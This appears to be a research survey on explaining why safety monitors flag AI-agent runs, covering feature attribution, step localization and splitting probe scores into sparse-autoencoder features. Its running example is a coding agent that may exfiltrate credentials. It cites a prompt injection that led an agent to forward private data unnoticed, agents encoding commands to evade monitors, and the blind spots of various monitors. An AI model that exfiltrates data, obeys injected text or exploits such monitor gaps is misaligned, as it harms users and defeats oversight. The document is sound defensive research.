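Several researchers have proposed ways to choose the reference automatically. *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling* (2020) proposes collecting cases that the detector confidently scores as normal and using the one nearest to the anomaly. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (Sipple and Youssef, 2022) first groups the normal cases into clusters, so that the candidates cover every kind of normal operation. For agents, those kinds might include storage repairs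 and deployments. But the nearest normal run may not match the flagged one on the feature a team wants to hold fixed. In the running case, a typical run at (1, 1) is closer than the one at (2, 1.8), and using it as the reference splits the score almost evenly. A team that wants to hold credential reads fixed has to select a reference run that matches the flagged one on them.

Another option is to average over many references. *Multiscale Feature Attribution for Outliers* (2023), which deals with unusual spectra, finds the common all-zero reference inappropriate and describes a method that averages over cases drawn from the data. Averaging avoids dependence on one arbitrary case, but it again compares the flagged run with runs in general, which is why the second row of the table is so close to the first.

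### Reconstruction error

Many anomaly detectors are autoencoders, networks that compress a record into a few numbers and then rebuild it. They learn from normal data, so they tend to rebuild unusual records badly. The anomaly score is the total squared error, Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)², where x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt value of feature i. Each term is one feature's share of the score, so dividing the score among features requires no further computation.

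The network rebuilds every feature from the same compressed summary, so an unusual value in one feature can add error to others. Suppose a linear autoencoder compresses credential reads and deployments into one number. Its best reconstruction of the flagged run (2, 0) is (1, 1), which leaves a squared error of 1 on each feature. Half the error would fall on deployments even if the agent had only read extra credentials during an ordinary repair.

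The problem gets worse with a third feature. Suppose uploads have the same 0.9 correlation with the other two features, and the run is 2 standard deviations above average on credential reads and uploads but average on deployments. The autoencoder reconstructs all three at 1.33, so two-thirds of the squared error falls on deployments, the only feature with an ordinary value.

Recent results on per-feature scores are mixed. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) tested three detectors, including one that used reconstruction error, and all three were good at finding anomalies in time series. But their per-feature scores were almost no better than random at locating the anomalous dimensions. The scores were least accurate on disk faults that affected only 4 to 12 dimensions on average, and most accurate on faults that affected about 140. This is discouraging because a misbehaving agent might well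 change only a few features.

*Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) had more success with a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of a recording. Its plain error map agreed with human annotations more reliably than the other attribution methods tested on the same network. Compared with an ordinary autoencoder, the masked version gave better explanations but was slightly worse at detection, so a team may have to trade one for the other.

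### Tests on anomalies with known causes

To test an attribution method, researchers need anomalies whose responsible features they already know. None of the studies below used agent runs.

Tritscher and colleagues used two datasets. One came from a business simulation in which participants committed fraud, and auditing experts marked the features that indicated each of the 86 cases. The other contained 57 photographs of damaged wire mesh with the defects outlined. The table gives the AUROC for ranking responsible features above irrelevant ones.

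| Reference | SHAP, fraud | Integrated gradients, fraud | SHAP, images | Integrated gradients, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Zeros | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Nearest normal case | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Optimized | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.96 |

On the fraud data, switching between SHAP and integrated gradients changed the result by less than 0.05, while switching the reference changed it by more than 0.3.

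The optimized references use Takeishi and Kawahara's idea of lowering the score as far as possible while staying close to the original. They did best in three of the four columns, but Tritscher and colleagues found that the optimized images looked identical to the damaged ones. The bent wire was still there, and tiny pixel changes had made the detector score the image as normal. An attribution from such a reference may describe the detector accurately, but it doesn't compare the anomaly with anything a person would call normal.

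The nearest normal case performed poorly as a reference on fraud, which casts doubt on the advice to compare a run with a similar one. This is possibly because the nearest record still differs from the fraudulent one in many irrelevant details, and each receives part of the anomaly score. A reference that differed only in the relevant features might do better, but choosing it requires knowing which features are relevant.

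Sipple and Youssef reached a more favorable result. They measured attribution error, the average absolute difference between a method's shares and those based on technicians' labels, which divide the blame equally among the relevant features. They tested 406 anomalous readings from building ventilation and 448 from a light aircraft:

| Data | Integrated gradients, nearest normal case | SHAP | LIME |
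|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | 7.5% | 13.1% | 13.8% |
| Aircraft | 6.0% | 7.4% | 12.8% |

These errors look small mainly because the measure divides by the number of features. Assigning zero to every feature would give an error of 8.3% on the ventilation data, which has 12 features, and 6.3% on the aircraft data, which has 16. Integrated gradients did only slightly better than that. The readings also come from only two faults, a failing temperature sensor and a failing fuel pump. Integrated gradients was the only method that used the nearest normal case as its reference, so that choice may explain its advantage.

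Takeishi and Kawahara created anomalies by changing one feature of a normal record, usually by one to two standard deviations. They did this 100 times for each of six datasets and four detectors, and scored each method by the reciprocal of the changed feature's rank, so first place earned 1 and second place 0.5. For a detector that models the density of the data, their lowest-score method averaged 0.78 over the six datasets. With this detector, SHAP did better when its references were closer, averaging 0.64 with the eight nearest normal records and 0.48 with eight cluster centers.

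For an autoencoder, though, the default of plain reconstruction error and the paper's method, which takes more compute, both averaged about 0.72. They may have scored the same because the test changed a single feature independently of the others.

Diop also ran SHAP and LIME on the artificial anomalies used to test WAND. When individual features were extreme, SHAP scored 0.89 at ranking the responsible features first, and LIME scored 0.59. When the anomaly instead broke a correlation between features, such as "read credentials without deploying," SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME scored 0.50, which is no better than chance.

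These choices help explain why methods disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The paper traces such differences to hidden mathematical choices, including the reference and the meaning of an absent feature. A monitoring team should therefore print the reference next to the shares.

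### Interactions that a list of shares hides

With absent features marginalized out, the combination of the two features accounts for 17.05 of the running case's 21.05 points. Shapley's formula divides those 17.05 points equally between the two, so credential reads get 12.53 points in total and deployments get 8.53.

A reviewer who sees only those two numbers can't tell that most of the score came from the combination of the two features. On a project where the features were uncorrelated, a run 3.5 standard deviations above average on one and 2.9 on the other would get nearly the same two numbers. That run would have two separate oddities, and the reviewer could investigate each one alone.

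The equal split can also give a large share to a feature that nobody touched. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and tampered only with the second. As the tampering grew, the probability that a test based on Shapley values would wrongly flag the first sensor approached 1. Likewise, in the running case, if credential reads rise from 2 to 4 standard deviations above average, the share for deployments rises from 8.5 to 34.1, although deployments haven't changed.

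Blum and colleagues found that scoring each sensor separately avoids this error, and they prove that it works as well as Shapley values when the features are independent. But for the coding run, separate scores would be 4 and 0, leaving out the 17.05 points that make the run unusual.

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser instead divide the score into a table of pairwise contributions. A run 1 standard deviation above average on credential reads and 1 below on deployments scores 20, and the table assigns about 19 of those points to the pair. But the table measures each feature from its mean, so a feature at its mean has no interactions. Deployments are at their mean in the flagged run, so the table assigns all 21.05 points to credential reads and none to the pair.

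Diop's detector, WAND, has a similar weakness. Its direction "credential reads minus deployments" shows the combination. But WAND turns directions into a list of features by multiplying each feature's weight by the feature's distance from the median, and deployments drop out of the list again.

For this run, the most informative display would show 4 for credential reads alone and 17 for credential reads without the usual deployments. A monitor with many features would have too many pairs of features to list, so it could show a reviewer only the few with the largest scores.

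## Finding the steps that led to the flag

A reviewer told that a run "read credentials without deploying" knows what is odd about it but still has 400 steps to search. Localization means identifying the steps where the suspicious behavior occurs. For the coding run, these would be step 212, where the agent read a credentials file, and step 305, where it uploaded a file.

There are three main ways to find the steps that led to a flag: score each step or short window of steps separately, remove steps and see how the monitor's score changes, or train a model to identify the step from the run. Most tests of these methods come from research on debugging, where an agent has failed at its task and a developer wants to know why. In these tests, the best general-purpose models identify the right step less than 40% of the time on failed runs averaging about 30 steps.

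### Which step counts as the right one

Liu and colleagues built a verifier, TrajAD, to identify the first step where something goes wrong. *FALAT* (2026), a debugging method, searches for the decisive error, meaning one whose correction would have led to the right outcome. Someone reviewing flags may instead want to find the step that raised the monitor's score.

In the coding run, the first wrong step, the decisive step and the step that triggered the flag could all be different. If the agent is guilty, the first wrong step is 212, where it copies the keys. The decisive step could be 212 or 305, since correcting either would have kept the keys inside the company. An odd sentence in the agent's reasoning at step 260 may have triggered the flag instead.

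If the agent is innocent, no step is wrong or decisive, but something still raised the score. This is the usual case, since about 99% of the flags in the earlier example are false. A faithful method finds the step that raised the score. The benchmarks below test whether a method can find where the agent went wrong, so a good result on them doesn't show that it can explain a monitor's flags.

Definitions from debugging can also leave out misconduct. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) count a step as an error only if it is a decision that changes something rather than a passive read, is wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and takes the task away from any path that could still solve it. An agent that reads credentials, uploads them and then fixes the test has made no error by this definition. Rahman and colleagues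 looked for such harm in a separate safety audit, which found 65 unsafe actions, 77% of which a keyword search missed.

### Scoring each step or window

Suppose a detector gives every step an oddity score. Ordinary steps have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one step out of 400 scores 8. That step raises the run's average by 8/400 = 0.02. If the steps are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 1/√400 = 0.05 from run to run, so you couldn't detect the odd step from the average.

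In a window of 16 steps, a single step that scores 8 raises the average by 8/16 = 0.5, while the average's normal variation is 1/√16 = 0.25. In general, a step d standard deviations from the mean shifts the average of a w-step window by d/√w times its normal variation. Shorter windows are therefore better for finding a single strange step, but they can be worse when the strange behavior is spread over many steps. The table compares one step that scores 8 with 16 consecutive steps that each score 2. Each entry is the shift in the average divided by its normal variation.

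| Scores averaged over | One step scoring 8 | Sixteen steps scoring 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run (400 steps) | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Window of 16 steps | 2 | 8 |
| Single step | 8 | 2 |

*Trajectory Guard* tested several detectors that average over the steps of a run. The best had an F1 of 0.69 and missed 43% of the anomalous runs. The runs were short, with 11 steps counted as long, and averaging would dilute a strange step far more in a run of 400. Probes that average a model's activations over a run have the same problem. A model that read the steps in order did much better, with an F1 between 0.88 and 0.94 on synthetic anomalies. But it still compressed each run into 128 numbers, and its F1 fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of 11 or more. It also classifies only the run as a whole and doesn't identify the anomalous step.

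Scoring steps separately brings back the false alarms that build up over a long run. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, 33% of clean 400-step runs (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰) would contain at least one flagged step. *AgentDoG2* (2026) labels a run unsafe if any of its steps is unsafe. This definition is sensible, but a monitor that applies it step by step accumulates false alarms in the same way. Scoring windows of steps has the same problem. A 400-step run contains 25 separate windows of 16 steps, and in 44% of clean runs at least one window would average 2 or more standard deviations above normal.

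A stricter threshold helps if the strange step's score is high enough to exceed it. If scores were normally distributed, a threshold of about 4.6 standard deviations would falsely flag only 0.1% of clean 400-step runs and still catch a step scoring 8. Real scores probably have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so a team would have to set the threshold from runs that reviewers have cleared.

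Once a monitor has flagged a run, a localizer often names the highest-scoring step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests such a localizer, and *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) similarly picks the step with the lowest reward. These methods name a step in every run, including clean ones. The highest of 400 ordinary scores is typically about 3 standard deviations above the mean. That looks alarming unless the reviewer also sees how high the top step usually scores in a clean run.

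The choice of reference case matters here too. *STAPO* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's uncertainty at each step with its average uncertainty in other runs that reached the same state. The paper uses this comparison to train agents, but a monitor could use the same idea to compare a storage repair in which the agent opened a credentials file with other storage repairs. The monitor would need a stricter cut-off. *STAPO*'s usual outlier rule marks about 0.7% of normally distributed values, so it would mark at least one step in 94% of clean 400-step runs.

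A probe can also score each step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of small models at the last token of each step. With a 7-billion-parameter model and runs averaging nine steps, the highest-scoring step was the failing one 48% of the time. The best of three ways of prompting the same model identified the failing step 14% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain more information about the failing step than their answers show. That may be true, but the comparison favors the probe because it had learned from labeled runs and the prompted model had not.

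### Removing steps and rescoring

The most direct way to find out which step raised a score is to delete a step t from the trajectory T and run the monitor again:

drop(t) = score(T) − score(T without t).

Unlike the other two methods, deleting steps and rescoring the run tests the monitor itself. Suppose the coding run scores 82, and its score is 35 without step 212, 30 without step 305 and 25 without either. The separate drops of 47 and 52 add up to 99, but deleting both steps lowers the score by only 57. Deleting either step also removes the effect of having both in the run, so that effect is counted twice. If the agent had opened the credentials file again at step 214, deleting only step 212 or only step 214 might not change the score, and both would look irrelevant. Shapley values over steps would divide the credit more evenly in both cases but require many more scores.

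Testing all 400 steps separately requires 400 runs of the monitor, each on a nearly complete transcript. Deleting blocks of 20 steps first, then testing single steps within the blocks that affect the monitor's output, requires fewer runs. If steps 212 and 305 are in the only two such blocks, the total is 60. This method can still miss steps whose effect depends on another block.

Deleting a step also leaves a gap in the trajectory. Without step 212, the agent appears to have keys it never read, which a monitor might rate as more suspicious than the original. Replacing the step with an ordinary one avoids some of this, but the later steps then have to fit the replacement. Finding the decisive step is harder still, because it requires correcting a step and rerunning the agent from there, probably several times, since it may act differently each time.

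*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) avoids the gaps by building pairs of runs in a simulated customer-support desk. One run in each pair follows the correct six-step procedure, and the other has one edited call, such as a refund without an eligibility check. The software replays the edited run so that every later observation is genuine. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault.

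Mohammadi gave a 14-billion-parameter monitor only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged. The monitor flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, but it flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often, so the faulty step had no effect on its verdict. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

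This step-checking monitor also named the right step for all 209 faults it detected in the five types where the agent did something wrong. It did worse when the agent stopped too early, often naming a step that did not exist. That was arguably reasonable, because the fault was an action the agent never took. Over all 300 faults, it detected the fault and named the labeled step 72% of the time. The "missing deployments" in the coding run pose the same problem, because there is no step to open.

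A monitor can be good at locating faulty steps and still be unable to tell good runs from bad. A smaller model flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one, yet it identified the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged. A reviewer using that monitor would often go straight to the fault in a faulty run, but could not tell from the flag whether a run was faulty.

These results come from very short runs. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, which would be far too high for the traffic described earlier. The monitor also did worse on faults that arose naturally. When Mohammadi let a model act as the support agent, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, all of which ended too early. The step-checking monitor flagged only six of them, compared with 44 of the 50 planted faults of that type.

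Mohammadi's results also show why one rescoring may not be enough. Rerunning the request-and-reply monitor on a newer version of the software that hosts the model changed its verdict on 111 of 400 runs, although the input text was the same. Anyone measuring the effect of deleting a step should use the same software throughout and score the unaltered run several times to see how much the score varies when nothing is deleted.

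### Training a model to name the step

A trained model can identify a step after reading the run once, but training it requires labeled examples. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that human step labels are costly and often ambiguous, so researchers commonly plant errors at known steps.

Liu and colleagues did this to build TrajBench, the dataset behind TrajAD. They start with a correct run, choose a step, usually not an early one, and alter it in one of three ways:

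- To make the task fail, they put a flaw in the agent's reasoning or have it call the wrong tool.
- To make the run inefficient, they insert a useless loop or detour.
- To make the agent continue when it should stop, they remove a tool it needs, or insert a message that the task is complete and have it carry on.

A language model then writes the rest of the run to fit the altered step. The dataset contains 31,742 faulty runs, each paired with its original. People who checked a sample of 500 runs agreed with the labeled step 94.5% of the time.

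Liu and colleagues score localization by joint exact match. The model must give the right step number, and its description of the error must resemble the correct one, with a text similarity above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. After training, a 4-billion-parameter model met both conditions on 53.75% of the test set. Four untrained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters scored between 3% and 9%.

The second condition is there because models did suspiciously well without it. In early experiments, they scored up to about 71.5% on the step number alone, but they had often not identified what was wrong at that step. A bare step number is much less useful to a reviewer than one with a correct reason, especially if the problem is hard to see. Even the joint measure is a rough test of understanding. It compares strings of characters rather than meanings, so it could reject a correct description in different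 words or accept a wrong one that repeats the right words.

To see whether the skill transfers, Liu and colleagues trained a version without any runs from simulated physical environments and then tested it on such runs. It scored 38.25%, compared with 52.54% for a version trained on them and 11.48% for the untrained model. It detected faulty runs almost as well as the version trained on them, with an F1 of 83.1 compared with 83.8. When applied to a new kind of agent, such a verifier might therefore flag the right runs but point to the wrong steps.

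### Planted errors and natural ones

A model can find a planted error without working out what went wrong if the planting leaves traces in the text. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, looked for such traces in Who&When Pro, a benchmark whose designers plant an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. They trained a simple classifier on the words of individual steps. It found the error in 95% of runs from one agent system and all 311 runs from another, without comparing any step with the rest of the run.

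In the second system, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the error in all but one run. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on these runs, and both scored at least 99.7%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, the fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99 points, while general models without this training lost at most 9.

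TrajBench also contains planted errors followed by model-written text, so part of TrajAD's 53.75% could come from similar traces. The lower score on an unfamiliar domain is consistent with this, but also with the model having learned what errors look like in particular domains. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a rule based on a single trace left by the editing perfectly detected some of the planted faults. It did not count its results on planted faults as evidence.

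Xu and Gao also tested several methods on a benchmark called AFTraj, which has 108 planted failures and 55 natural ones. The table shows how often each method identified the right step.

| Method | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, one step at a time | 66% | 20% |
| Probe on a small model | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 55% |

The two trained methods did far worse on natural errors than on planted ones. Task type may explain part of the gap, because all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural failures came from other kinds of task. Among the 68 failures in the category that had both planted and natural errors, the gap shrank to 13 points for the word classifier and 9 for the probe, and could have been chance. Still, a team that trains a localizer on planted errors should test it on natural ones before relying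 on it.

The error's position can also make it easier to guess. In one of the Who&When Pro systems, the error was in the final step 52% of the time, so a rule that always picked the last step would be right 52% of the time without reading the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends subtracting the accuracy of the best such rule from a method's accuracy, which leaves only the part that comes from reading the run.

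### How well frontier models do

The next table gives the best exact-step accuracy among the models tested by Zheng and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues. Who&When is an older benchmark with natural failures. Rahman and colleagues built the Traverse benchmark from real agent runs, in which people marked the first mistake.

| Runs | Average steps | Best accuracy | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated | 9 | 52% | GPT-5.6 Terra |
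| Who&When, hand-crafted | 29 | 39% | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Traverse, science | 10 | 63% | GPT-5.5 |
| Traverse, software engineering | 28 | 27% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Traverse, terminal use | 33 | 32% | GPT-5.5 |

Claude Opus 5, a newer model, scored 51% and 36% on the two parts of Who&When. Judging from the percentages, Zheng and colleagues seem to have used only 63 and 28 runs, so differences of a few points between models mean little. On 126 of the automatically generated runs, the best method in CatchBench named the right step 45% of the time, compared with 12% for random guessing. Companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

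Accuracy is lower on the longer runs in both benchmarks, and none of these average lengths is close to 400 steps. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) attributes the difficulty of very long runs to irrelevant history, which dilutes the signs of failure. Dilution can therefore affect a language model even though it doesn't average anything.

Exact accuracy may be too strict a standard for reviewing flags, because a reviewer can easily read the three steps on either side of the named one. On the software runs, GPT-5.5 named the exact step 22% of the time and came within three steps 49% of the time. But about half of its answers were more than three steps off, and a reviewer who finds nothing suspicious near the named step can't tell whether the run is clean or the localizer named the wrong step.

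Rahman and colleagues say that detecting a failed run is much easier than locating the mistake, but their detection scores should be compared with those of a monitor that flags every run. About three-quarters of the terminal runs had failed, so such a monitor would get an F1 of 86 on them. The best model got 88. On the software runs, the monitor would get 68, and the best model got 70. The best model was clearly ahead only on the science runs, with 80 against 54.

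In *HINTBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) test something closer to what a safety monitor looks for. Their 596 runs average 24 steps, and the risky ones contain harmful mistakes that nobody provoked, such as sending money without confirming the recipient. They made most of the risky runs by inserting one to three such mistakes into safe runs. On these synthetic runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 of 80 for separating risky runs from safe ones, 58 for finding the risky steps, and 36 when it also had to classify each mistake as one of 12 kinds. People scored 91, 90 and 73 on these three tasks.

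Even these localization scores are lenient, because an answer within three steps of the correct one counts as correct, a range that can cover 29% of a 24-step run. The gap between people and models may also be smaller than it appears, because Wang and colleagues kept only runs on which all three annotators agreed. More reasoning did not improve Sonnet's score for naming both the step and the mistake, which was 37 without extended reasoning and 36 with the largest budget.

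Training on natural errors looks more promising. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model, on steps that people had marked correct or incorrect. Because most steps are correct, a model that approves everything can score well on a simple average. They therefore scored Scout's step labels by multiplying the share of correct steps it approved by the share of incorrect steps it caught, so the labels scored zero if it approved every step of a failed run. They report that Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger general models, and that it could still locate them in science runs, which it had not trained on.

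### Harm spread over innocent steps

Sometimes no single step explains the flag. In one failure that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent runs out of disk space and clears the largest directory it can find. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the directory held the only copy of a long experiment. About 43% of the failed runs they studied had no single turning point.

Mistakes also lead to more mistakes. In the software runs, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% after a wrong one. So if a localizer picks a late step, that step may be a consequence of an earlier mistake, and the reviewer may need to read backwards to find the source.

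*TRACE* (2026) describes a case that resembles the guilty reading of the coding run. A user asked an agent to read an email, and the agent followed an instruction in it by forwarding a private itinerary to an outsider. Two trained monitors judged the run safe. The problem was that information from a private source went to an outside recipient, though nothing in the wording was harmful.

Scoring pairs of steps could catch this, but a 400-step run has 79,800 pairs. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per pair, a clean run of that length would produce about 80 false alarms. It is better to score only pairs where the later step uses something from the earlier one. FALAT and *DeFA* (2026) both use dependencies between steps to guide the search for errors.

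For the coding run, such a search would check whether anything the agent read at step 212 appears in the file it uploaded at step 305. If the keys are in the file, the reviewer has a specific reason to escalate and only needs to check where the file went. If the file contains only sample data, the reviewer has some reason to dismiss the flag, which a list of the two most suspicious steps would not provide. But a simple text match would miss keys that the agent had encoded before uploading them, and OpenAI has found agents encoding commands to get past its monitors.

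## Tracing a flag back to features inside the model

A reviewer who knows that steps 212 and 305 raised the score still doesn't know what the monitor detected there. If the monitor is a probe, the reviewer can use simple arithmetic to divide its score among features of the agent's activations, many of which have short descriptions, such as "passwords and access keys." The arithmetic is exact, but it usually leaves part of the score without a named feature, and the descriptions can be wrong.

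These methods need access to the activations of the agent's model, so they suit a company that monitors its own agents. They don't explain scores from the language-model monitors that OpenAI and Anthropic describe, because those scores come from a second model's activations.

### How a probe combines token scores

A linear probe applies its weights u and constant c to the activation xⱼ of each token j, giving the score sⱼ = u·xⱼ + c. It then needs a rule for turning thousands of token scores into one. Suppose that 20 tokens out of 10,000 score 6, and all the others, including the last, score −1:

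| Rule | Overall score | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −1 | The final token alone |
| Mean | −0.99 | Every token equally |
| Maximum | 6 | The highest-scoring token |
| Attention | 0.6 | Mainly tokens with a high learned weight |

An attention probe learns a second list of numbers, q, which decides how much each token counts:

score = Σⱼ αⱼsⱼ, where αⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·xₖ).

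In the table, each of the 20 suspicious tokens has 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, so together they make up 23% of the total weight.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared how well these rules detect high-stakes conversations, such as those about medical advice, where a model's answer could have serious consequences. Attention did best on average, the mean was slightly behind, and the last token did consistently poorly. The best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

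*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* found that probes that use attention raise too many false alarms on long inputs. The paper's alternative, MultiMax, learns several lists of weights, takes the highest-scoring token for each and adds up those scores. This also makes a flag easier to trace, because a probe with ten lists gets its whole score from at most ten tokens. But an activation also reflects the text before it, so finding the highest-scoring token doesn't show what the probe reacted to. The token might be just the period after a suspicious sentence.

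### Splitting a probe's score

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of directions, using only a few for each activation. Each direction is a feature, and the SAE computes how strongly each feature is present. An activation x is then

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + r,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is its strength, and r is the remainder that the SAE failed to rebuild. Multiplying both sides by the probe's weights splits the score in the same way:

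u·x = f₁(u·d₁) + f₂(u·d₂) + … + u·r.

Each feature's contribution to the probe's score is its strength times the overlap between its direction and the probe's weights. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, use this breakdown without the remainder to study a probe for truthfulness.

Suppose a probe whose constant is zero gives a score of 3.1 at the end of the upload in step 305:

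| Feature | Strength | Overlap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords and access keys | 7 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Sending data elsewhere | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Routine test repair | 4 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| Remainder | | | 1.3 |

The named features account for 1.8 points, so 42% of the score has no named cause. If the threshold were 2, the named features alone would not have triggered the flag. A reviewer would not know this from an explanation that lists only "passwords and access keys" and "sending data elsewhere".

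The remainder can be substantial. The SAE that Tiwari and colleagues used had a normalized error of 0.21, so it missed roughly a fifth of the activation's squared length. The remainder's share of a probe's score could be much larger or smaller than that, because it depends on how much the remainder overlaps with the probe's weights. A monitoring team therefore has to calculate that share for each flag.

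The split is exact for a linear probe that uses the last token, the mean or the maximum. With attention, it is exact only if the token weights αⱼ are held fixed, so it doesn't explain why the probe gave some tokens more weight. The split doesn't apply to the many Gemini probes that first pass the activations through a small neural network. A team could use Shapley values or integrated gradients instead, but both require choosing a reference case.

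Even the simple split implicitly compares the run's activation with one of all zeros. Suppose the access-key feature contributes 1.2 points in an average storage repair. Subtracting this average for comparable runs would show that only 0.2 of the feature's 1.4 points set the flagged run apart.

### Why the list of features can change

An SAE estimates all the feature strengths in one quick pass instead of searching for the best combination, so it can get them wrong even when they add up to the right activation. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that wrong strengths make the attribution wrong, and that the errors are largest when features are correlated. Access keys and deployments often occur together in coding runs, so an SAE might assign some of one feature's strength to the other.

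The probe's weights can also depend on arbitrary choices in training. Tiwari and colleagues trained several logistic regression probes that differed only in how strongly the training penalized large weights. All had a training accuracy of at least 98%, but the probe with the strongest penalty shared only about 4 of its top 30 features with the probe that had no penalty. The split into features would still describe each probe correctly, but another equally accurate probe might flag the run for a different reason.

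Another problem is massive activations, extremely large values that many language models produce in a few positions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that in the middle layers of ten models, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variation in activations. An SAE can rebuild that direction from many different combinations of features, and each training run finds a different one. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second SAE trained on the same data, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

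Massive activations also make an SAE look more complete than it is. One SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction. If a probe relies on that other variation, the SAE could leave a large part of the probe's score unexplained.

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recurred in another training run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The problem was much milder in Gemma-2-9B, the model Tiwari and colleagues studied. A team using another model could train two SAEs and show reviewers only the features that appear in both.

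### Whether the descriptions are right

A language model usually names a feature by reading the passages where the feature is strongest and writing a short description. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, checked these descriptions for GPT-2 features that respond to a single word. Such features should be the easiest to describe, but only 64% of the descriptions contained the word. The test is strict, since it would reject "small numbers" for a feature that responds to "seven." Still, the result suggests that a reviewer can't rely on a description to state exactly what a feature responds to.

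Other features have accurate descriptions that don't help a reviewer, such as "punctuation marks." *AuditBench* (2026), which tests ways of uncovering hidden behaviors in models, gives an auditing agent a list of SAE features. It first uses a language model to discard both features that concern only syntax or other low-level details and tokens whose features don't form a coherent group.

This filtering makes an explanation easier to read, but if a probe had learned to react to punctuation, it would hide that. A display could show the total contribution of the discarded features on one line labeled "unlisted features." Natural language autoencoders, which the next section covers, avoid a fixed list of features by describing the whole activation in words.

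### Building the monitor from readable features

If a team trains the probe on SAE features instead of raw activations, the probe's score excludes whatever the SAE fails to rebuild. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) does this with two probes for agents. One predicts whether the next step needs a tool, and the other predicts whether a tool call carries low, medium or high risk. But each score can still be a sum over many features, which is hard for a reviewer to follow.

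GateWatch, which Spanioli and David (2026), in *GATEWATCH*, introduce, reduces the whole monitor to a short logical rule. An invented rule for the coding run might be "access keys AND outside address AND NOT deployment." GateWatch builds its rules in three stages:

1. It turns each SAE feature into yes-or-no questions: whether the feature is on at the last token, whether it is on anywhere, and whether it is on at least twice.
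2. It ranks the questions by how differently the two classes answer them, |P(yes | positive) − P(yes | negative)|, and keeps the top few. A feature that is on in 60% of bad runs and 10% of clean ones would score 0.5.
3. It constructs candidate rules from AND, OR, NOT and XOR ("exactly one of the two"), and keeps the one that is most accurate on separate validation examples.

Spanioli and David tested GateWatch on Gemma-2-9B with 24 text classification tasks, including spam, sentiment and paraphrase. With at most five logical operations, GateWatch's rules had a mean accuracy of 80.49% and used 3.8 features on average. A probe with access to all 16,384 features of one SAE scored 81.66%, and the best probes on raw activations scored 83.84%.

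This comparison favors GateWatch because its rules could use every token and all 42 layers, while the other probes used only the last token at layer 20. When Spanioli and David gave GateWatch the same limited access, its accuracy fell to 74.02%, 7.64 points below the full SAE probe. Short rules therefore lose accuracy, and GateWatch makes up most of the loss by choosing from a much larger pool of features.

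The results also depend on the task. GateWatch beat the full SAE probe by 2.57 points on average when the answer depended on which concepts a text contained, as in spam detection. It trailed by 5.58 points when the answer depended on how parts of the text related to each other. Many questions about agents depend on such relationships, such as whether the uploaded file contains the keys from step 212.

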